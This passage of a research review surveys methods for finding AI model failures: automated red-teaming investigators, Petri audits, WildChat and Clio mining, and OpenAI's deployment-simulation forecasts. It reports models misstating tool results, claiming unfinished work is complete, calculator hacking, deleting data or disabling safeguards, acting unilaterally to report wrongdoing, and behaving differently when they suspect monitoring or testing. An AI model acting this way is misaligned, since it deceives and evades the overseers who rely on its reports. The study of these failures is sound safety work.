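The fourth step is there because the investigator otherwise settles on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat the wanted text. The whole procedure aims to maximize the average of

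log *p*(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log *q*(*x* | *y*) + β₂ log *p*(*x*)

over the prompts *x* that the investigator writes for a response *y*. The target model supplies the probabilities *p*, and *q* is the probability that the investigator writes that prompt. The first term rewards success, the second variety and the third fluency.

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability that *x* was the prompt, given the response *y*. The investigator would then sample the causes of a failure in realistic proportions, at least according to the model's estimate of how common each text is.

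In their test on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The ideal investigator then weights a prompt by only *p*(*x*)^(1/6), where *p*(*x*) is its likelihood as text. If two prompts are equally effective but one is a million times less likely as text, it would appear only ten times less often. Because the fluency term is so weak, much of the prompts' naturalness probably comes from starting with a pretrained language model.

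One experiment looked for hallucinations, using 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as targets. For a question about why matadors wave red capes, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model's reply supported the myth that red angers it. For 85% of the false answers, at least one of 25 prompts led the model to support the false answer.

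That figure probably overstates how often the model was wrong. The oracle that judged the replies was another copy of Llama-3.1 8B, so it was no better than the model it was judging. Some successes are also debatable. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story. Most people would call that fiction, not a hallucination. The later training steps also added little here, since an investigator trained with only the first two already succeeded on 82%.

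Recorded prompts can make this kind of synthesis stronger. In a separate test with 50 harmful requests, Li and colleagues used prompts from WildChat, the public collection of conversations, in the first step. The resulting investigator also got harmful replies to 26% of the requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model it had not trained against. When they replaced WildChat with an artificial dataset, the rate fell to zero. One likely reason is that WildChat contains attacks people wrote.

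### Simulating whole conversations with Petri

Li and colleagues' investigator writes a single prompt, so it misses failures that develop over a longer exchange. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates whole conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, for example to place the model in a fictional company and see what it does when it discovers wrongdoing. An "auditor" model then plans the scenario, plays the user, and makes up tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach.

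According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a judge model reads the finished transcript and scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10, with written reasons that cite particular messages. It also rates the audit itself, including how plausible the scenario was.

Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models. In some scenarios, models given a lot of freedom tried to report their company's wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time and found that the models' decision to report depended on how much autonomy they had, whether the company's leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

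The auditor's conversations can be fluent but implausible. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before the tested model sees it and triggers a rewrite if the message is too unrealistic. It also gave the seeds more specific details, such as names and locations, so that the auditor had less to invent. Realism matters partly because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

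In the revised, more realistic audits, several models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that opportunities for bad behaviour now came later, amid mundane material, and that some models had missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that the model never reached the situation the seed was meant to test.

Using material from real deployments makes audits more realistic than polishing invented scenarios does, at least for coding. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases. This raised their score for how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks.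 Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

Petri's scores are not failure rates and are better used to compare models on the same seeds. Version 2.0 has 181 seeds, and Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores depend on how many of them could bring out a given behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary. Petri also explores only the kinds of situation that someone has written a seed for.

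### WildChat and other recorded prompts

Early text mining used real text, but not messages people had written to chatbots. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, consists of text openings taken from the kind of web text that models train on. The tester checks whether a model continues them with something toxic.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) collected conversations by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users didn't need an account, but before they could start, they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data and then confirm a second message. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots recorded 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Software removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, and Zhao and colleagues replaced each address with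 a code.

About 22% of WildChat's conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and just over half of the messages were in English. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% began with a request for creative writing or similar help and only 7% with a request for help with coding. People who seek out a free, anonymous chatbot probably differ from ordinary customers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of WildChat's user messages as toxic, compared with 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, and 0.2% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share.

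These counts depend heavily on the oracle. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8% of the user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both Detoxify and OpenAI's tool. Zhao and colleagues looked at messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. OpenAI's tool alone would have missed around 40% of the messages that at least one classifier flagged.

About three quarters of the replies came from GPT-3.5, so the failures on record are mostly those of a model that was already weak by 2024. The prompts are still useful for testing newer models, which failed far less often on the ones researchers replayed. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes of non-conversational activity in the later data. The paper uses only the conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

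### Grouping conversations with Clio

A company that receives millions of conversations a day cannot read them all, and its users may not want it to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, the system Anthropic built to address both problems. A model first summarizes each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Clio then embeds the summaries and groups them by k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

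To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations stray from their topic more than artificial ones, so 94% is probably close to the best case. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio groups conversations by what people are doing, not by how well the model did it, so an analyst needs another signal to find failures, such as the share of refusals in each group. Anthropic has used Clio this way to find topics on which its safety classifiers flagged too much or too little. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam, a pattern that is not visible in any single conversation.

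Clio protects privacy in four layers. Models leave private details out of the conversation summaries and again out of the group descriptions, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains something private. Because Clio discards small groups, it may miss a failure that has affected only a handful of people.

### Looking for unhappy users

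Users' reactions can point to failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. Only conversations from users whose settings allow this are included. The models consider whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and explain what went wrong, with quotations as evidence. Models then cluster the problems to find common themes.

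In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and named a different earthquake in another place. When the user objected, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. Without asking, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows and offered no backup, and the user reported losing all their data.

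User reactions can reveal mistakes that an ordinary oracle might miss. In the second case, a judge that read only the request and the code might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake became clear only after the user ran the code.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Searching only those conversations is therefore more efficient, but it misses most violations unless such conversations are very common. If the mood worsens in a share *s* of all conversations, those conversations make up a share 2*s*/(1 + *s*) of the ones with violations. That is under 10% when *s* is 5%. Sheahan doesn't report *s*. The doubling may also be slightly inflated, since a judge might be more likely to find fault with a reply when the user is annoyed.

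The signal is weakest when the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem; in 12% the failure was clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. In many cases the user accepted a confident wrong answer or left.

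The 79% is high partly because 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. OpenAI's judges also detect subtler changes of tone, so they may catch some of what Potts and Sudhof count as invisible.

The labels also have a weakness. At this stage, Opus 4.6 worked from a list of tags that three models had assigned, without reading the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose this approach because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then agreed on 94% of cases, compared with 86% when each read the conversations directly. But two judges given the same list will tend to agree even if the list is wrong.

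Searching by mood also misses harm to other people. One of Sheahan's cases was a draft message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The judge flagged it only because it wrongly attributed the distress in the draft to the user, and it would probably have missed the scam if the draft had been cheerful.

### Privacy, access and readability

Synthesis is clearly better for privacy than mining because nobody has to read real conversations. It loses some of that advantage when the generator learns from recorded prompts, as Li and colleagues' investigator model did. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but the dataset's coded IP addresses and browser details could still let researchers link one person's conversations. Clio keeps analysts away from the raw text but doesn't mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack designed to extract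 private information from Clio's output.

Outside researchers have less access than companies to what these methods need. ARCA needs a model's gradients, and an investigator needs the probabilities of particular responses from the model it trains against. Petri needs only the public interface, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model as soon as that model is on sale. Mining doesn't need access to a model's internals either, but it needs recent conversations, and the companies hold nearly all of them. Outsiders have WildChat, which they can search with the free tool *WildVis* (2024), and ShareChat, a newer public collection that runs to October 2025. They can't check OpenAI's findings about mood, because the conversations are private and Sheahan could publish only paraphrased examples.

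Failures in mined prompts can be hard to see, even though the prompts are in a person's own words. Potts and Sudhof found that checking a single conversation could take extensive research because users asked about difficult code or switched between languages. ARCA's output is even harder to read. A Petri transcript is easier to follow than either because the researcher knows what the seed was meant to test and can read the judge's explanation of its score.

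People can misjudge why a model failed even when the prompt is readable. Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned ordinary English text and could delete an average of 61% of the tokens without changing Pythia's continuation. A reader may therefore blame a failure on words that had no effect on the output. Deleting words one at a time and rerunning the model can show which ones mattered. This takes little compute and works equally well on mined and synthesized prompts.

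## Do the failures found predict what happens after release?

A developer who finds a failure, whether by mining or by synthesis, still does not know how many users will run into it. AdaVision, for example, finds kinds of web images on which a classifier often fails, but it does not estimate how often people upload such images. In its deployment simulation, OpenAI replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to try to estimate failure rates before release. It can check the estimates against real conversations once the model is released.

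### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues make a forecast in five steps:

1. They cut recent conversations with the current model off at randomly chosen user messages.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and freeze it. The grader is a prompt that tells another model, GPT-5 Thinking, what to look for in the reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
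5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Freezing the graders stops anyone from adjusting them later to fit the forecast, but it does not make them accurate. If a grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half what they should be and will still agree.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations held from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. (There was no GPT-5.3 reasoning model, according to the safety report OpenAI released with GPT-5.4, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).) The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

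The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly in early March 2026, around the time of the release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with. Correcting each mistake made deployment simulation look worse.

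### Real prompts are not always representative prompts

Williams and colleagues compared how well deployment simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts" predict whether a kind of disallowed content will become more or less common after release. The challenging prompts are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI already used them to test new models. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%).

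Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods differed on only five, three of which were about extremism. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, extremist replies in real traffic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, but neither model had failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so the set showed no change. The same happened at the next two releases. Without the extremism cases, the score would be nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

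A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate changed little, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

The failure rate on challenging prompts can also change a lot when the rate in real traffic hardly changes. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.4 failed on none, but the rate in real traffic only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues used the results of earlier models to convert the challenging-prompt scores into expected rates in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, this gave 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

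The challenging prompts are real but not representative, because OpenAI chose prompts that had made earlier models fail. The set therefore measures how a new model handles old failures and can miss new failures on other prompts. ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs, has the same limitation.

The challenging prompts are also a weak baseline for predicting exact rates because of how OpenAI chose them. Deployment simulation came closer to the actual rates in six of the nine categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods. The p-value for that advantage was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the final figure should not count as confirmation.

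### The assumption that nothing changes

Deployment simulation did not beat, overall, the much simpler forecast that each failure will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Measured, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
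| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The study's most impressive result is its forecast that lying about tools would triple. A forecast of no change would have missed the increase. But the study's forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were both wrong about the direction of change.

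Williams and colleagues compared the two methods with a score that penalizes a forecast according to how improbable it makes the outcome. If the forecast is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

For a rare behaviour with measured rate *q* and forecast rate *p*, this penalty exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about *q* log(*q*/*p*) − (*q* − *p*). Common behaviours therefore affect the penalty much more than rare ones. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and 3.5 for extremism, yet the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the penalty.

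Deployment simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to deployment simulation about two times in three (p = 0.66).

That result depended on a few categories. With the fabricated facts category excluded, the average would have favoured deployment simulation. The grader for that category may also be the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that it is known to be less precise there than in other categories, which makes it harder to tell whether GPT-5.4 fabricated more facts than the forecast implied.

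Two other figures make the forecasts look stronger than they are. The first is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others with every model, so even predicting no change from an earlier model gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for deployment simulation and for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The second figure is the median error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for deployment simulation, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives nearly the same median for GPT-5.4.

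Deployment simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Before release, though, a developer sees only the forecast. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of these and in the opposite direction in three.

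The problem arises partly because this compares a simulated rate with a real one, so any bias in the replay looks like a change in the model. Replaying the same conversations with both models and comparing the two simulated rates removes much of that bias. OpenAI used this comparison in the GPT-5.6 card.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit, run on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, would have found it before release. This was an easy test, because the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

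The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurs in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. However, they assume that the audit always finds a kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success is little evidence for that.

The forecast rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The behaviour had become three times as common, but a developer relying on the forecast would have concluded that it had almost disappeared.

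To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *r*(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's time, *r*(5.4 → 5.4) the rate when it answers conversations from its own time, and *r*(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast's error. The first factor on the right measures the error from using older conversations. The second compares replayed and real replies in conversations from the same period, so it measures the error from the replay environment, meaning everything about the replay that differs from the live product. The two factors can partly cancel, for instance if older conversations make a failure look too common and the environment makes it look too rare.

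The older conversations never caused an error of more than about 2.5-fold, so the replay environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software, so if they are right, later forecasts should have fewer errors of this size.

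Changes in the conversations may not remain the smaller problem. Each of these models came out within months of the one before, and people used them in similar ways. A release that lets people do something new could change the conversations much more.

In most categories, failure rates varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks. More recent conversations should therefore help predict failure rates after release. The conversations from GPT-5.2's time in use ended on January 31, nearly six weeks before the period in which Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4.

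### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model can recognize a test even when it looks realistic to a person. If the model behaves differently as a result, its failure rate in the test will not predict its failure rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use, in simulated deployment and in traditional tests. They then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the traditional test transcripts as tests, depending on the kind of test, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. The usual signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

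The traditional tests included competition mathematics and well-known coding benchmarks, which nobody designed to look like ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognize nearly every synthetic test, including carefully written Petri scenarios. The close match between real and simulated conversations is also unsurprising, because everything before the last reply in the simulated ones is real.

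Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of the real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

A broader measure gave much higher rates. It counts what OpenAI calls "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when that is not part of the task. Metagaming occurred in 62% and 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

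In one test, OpenAI told a model not to use code for intermediate calculations. In its chain of thought, the model considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see it, and decided to obey. The model might have used code if it had believed nobody was watching, which the outcome alone would not show.

The distortion can also go the other way, since a model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic recreated the setting of a cybersecurity incident and used it to test two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both sometimes took harmful actions, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

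### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. Replaying its work is harder than replaying a chat because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and services at the time. Rebuilding that state in full is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous because it could leak or delete the data that the test is meant to protect.

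Williams and colleagues instead have another language model make up the tools' responses. They give this simulator four sources of information:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call can get an identical result, including errors such as a service being down
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
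- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the four sources and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

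That result depends on the judge. For later models, OpenAI used the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which picked the simulated ending 42% of the time in one comparison and 42.6% in another. This judge evidently detected some differences between the simulated and real endings, though its strength may not be the only reason for the change, since the tested models also differed.

A model may also detect clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may reflect how readily Astra mentions being tested. Astra's own rate in real use would be a better baseline.

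In the same replay, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a safeguard, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This 53% drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The drop was about 57% when OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test. The test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

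A forecast for coding agents also proved roughly accurate in real use. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that its simulation predicted more frequent serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. When employees started using GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. But some of the tasks replayed in the simulation came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's traffic.

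### Replaying WildChat

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's recent conversations, but they can replay WildChat conversations instead. Their predictions are then less accurate, with an average error of 2.44-fold rather than 1.75-fold. Williams and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

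Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either, which the graders for deception rely on. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a related analysis that adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and uses 19 categories, so its averages are not comparable with those above. It found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a failure's rate has doubled.

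WildChat can also reveal failures that did not exist when people wrote the prompts. In Sheahan and Carroll's replay, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, although the conversations were at least a year older than the model. For this failure, using the new model's replies mattered more than using new prompts.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the other categories. However, those six are among only eight misalignment categories, and the average error across all eight was 3.6-fold. The average could not be that low if most of the categories had errors that large on the same scale, so Sheahan and Carroll probably calculated the two figures differently. A separate statistical score also rated the agentic categories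 significantly worse, so the finding that estimates were worse for them is more trustworthy than the reported size of the difference.

WildChat likely did badly here because many of its conversations are so short. About two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where long agentic tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be an even worse guide for coding agents.

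### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll found that model rankings based on WildChat and Petri agree almost completely, even though WildChat contains mostly ordinary requests and Petri's synthetic conversations are designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight.

They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. GPT-5.4 decided what counted as misaligned, without a list of categories. Eleven of the models also appeared in a chart of Petri results that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published in January 2026. For those 11 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

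Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also governs high-stakes behaviour. If so, an outsider could learn something about dangerous behaviour from cheap replays of everyday prompts. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday weaknesses, such as agreeing too readily or making things up. The agreement would then be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour, and Petri's overall score would be a less specific measure of it than its scenarios suggest. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models only by Petri's scores for the most serious behaviours would help to decide, because the match with WildChat should be weaker if the second explanation is correct.

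The models' release dates may also explain much of the agreement. The two sets of scores showed similar trends over time. If newer models do better on nearly every measure of safety, two measures will both rank newer models above older ones even if they have little else in common. Comparing only models released within a few months of one another would be a harder test.

The WildChat ranking may also be biased, because an OpenAI model judged both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another developer would be a better check.

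### Who has checked the forecasts?

OpenAI invented deployment simulation, tested it on its own models and traffic, and used its own model as the grader. No one outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication. An outsider could repeat the WildChat replay and compare the results with the real failure rates OpenAI has published, but could not check those rates, because the conversations behind them are private.

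OpenAI's own checking has also been incomplete. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. By GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed the replay so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with what happened, so the fifth step, checking the forecast after release, failed for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. It could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of each version of the graders and running it on the new traffic, even after developing a better one.

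The GPT-5.6 card includes a check of the replay method. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast four changes it considered statistically significant, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Its significance threshold was lenient enough that about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. If it tested roughly 20 categories, two of the four changes could easily be false alarms. The simulation also contained no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the earlier replay caught only about a twentieth of that behaviour in GPT-5.4, so real traffic is needed to confirm its absence.

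Anthropic has done similar work, at least for coding. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test for destructive actions that Anthropic built by resampling transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic also uses the term "simulated deployments" for a quite different method, in which its researchers write scenarios where an agent's failure could do harm and run them with Petri. This can reveal what a model might do in a situation that has not yet arisen, but it provides no estimate of how often users will encounter it.

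## How many of a model's failures can each approach reach?

Coverage, the share of a model's failures that a search can reach, is harder to measure than a failure rate because nobody knows how many failures there are. The number found also depends on how the search is run. DASH's cluster counts, for example, would probably have been higher with more queries per object and lower with a looser threshold for merging similar photographs. A search that reports twice as many failures as another may only have run longer or split the same failures into smaller groups.

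### Estimating what a search has missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing, treating each new thing that a test reveals as a species. One of these methods, the Good-Turing estimator, gives the chance that the next test will reveal something new, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. In its simplest form,

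P(next one is new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 failures at random and sorts them into groups, 40 of which contain a single failure. The next failure then has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new group, so the known groups account for about 96% of the failures that users meet.

This kind of coverage is useful, but it reveals little about how many groups are missing. The other 4% could be 40 groups or 40,000, and the rarest could be the most harmful. The estimate also requires random sampling. AdaVision and DASH search near failures they have already found, so the groups they find only once are a poor guide to what remains. *STADS* describes the same difficulty with software tests that use earlier results to choose the next input, because discoveries can come in surges.

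### How rare a failure can a random sample catch?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 30 million. If a sample of 1 million contains no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

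One occurrence may not be enough for anyone to notice a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assume that ten are enough for their audit and accept a 0.5% chance of getting fewer, so a failure must be common enough to occur about 20 times in their sample on average. With roughly 700,000 conversations, their detection threshold is about 3 in 100,000. By the same standard, detecting a one-in-10-million failure would require 200 million conversations. Measuring its rate to within about 10% would require around 100 occurrences, or a billion conversations.

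### Sampling a risky group more heavily

A tester who knows where failures are likely can learn much more from the same number of conversations. Suppose 0.1% of traffic is questions about drug doses, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 of them. If the tester draws 10,000 conversations from all traffic, roughly ten will be about doses, and the tester can expect 0.01 failures among them. If all 10,000 are about doses, the tester can expect about ten failures.

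The tester then has to correct for having oversampled that group by multiplying the group's failure rate (0.001) by its share of traffic (0.001), which gives an estimate of one failure per million conversations. Because this estimate is based on only ten failures, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 per million.

The general version of this correction is called importance sampling:

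rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *F*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of drawing that conversation from real traffic, and *q* is its probability under the tester's sampling. The tester has to know the ratio *p*/*q*, which is 0.001 in the example. If the risky group is actually 0.2% of traffic, the estimate is half what it should be. Every conversation that can fail must have some chance of being in the sample. OpenAI's challenging prompts don't meet this condition, because they were all taken from earlier models' failures.

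Failures outside the risky group are harder to find. Suppose the model also gives dangerous answers in one in a million of the other conversations. That doubles the true rate, but a tester who samples only questions about doses will never see these failures. If the tester also sampled 10,000 of the other conversations, they would probably find no failures and could conclude only that the rate there is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate they just estimated.

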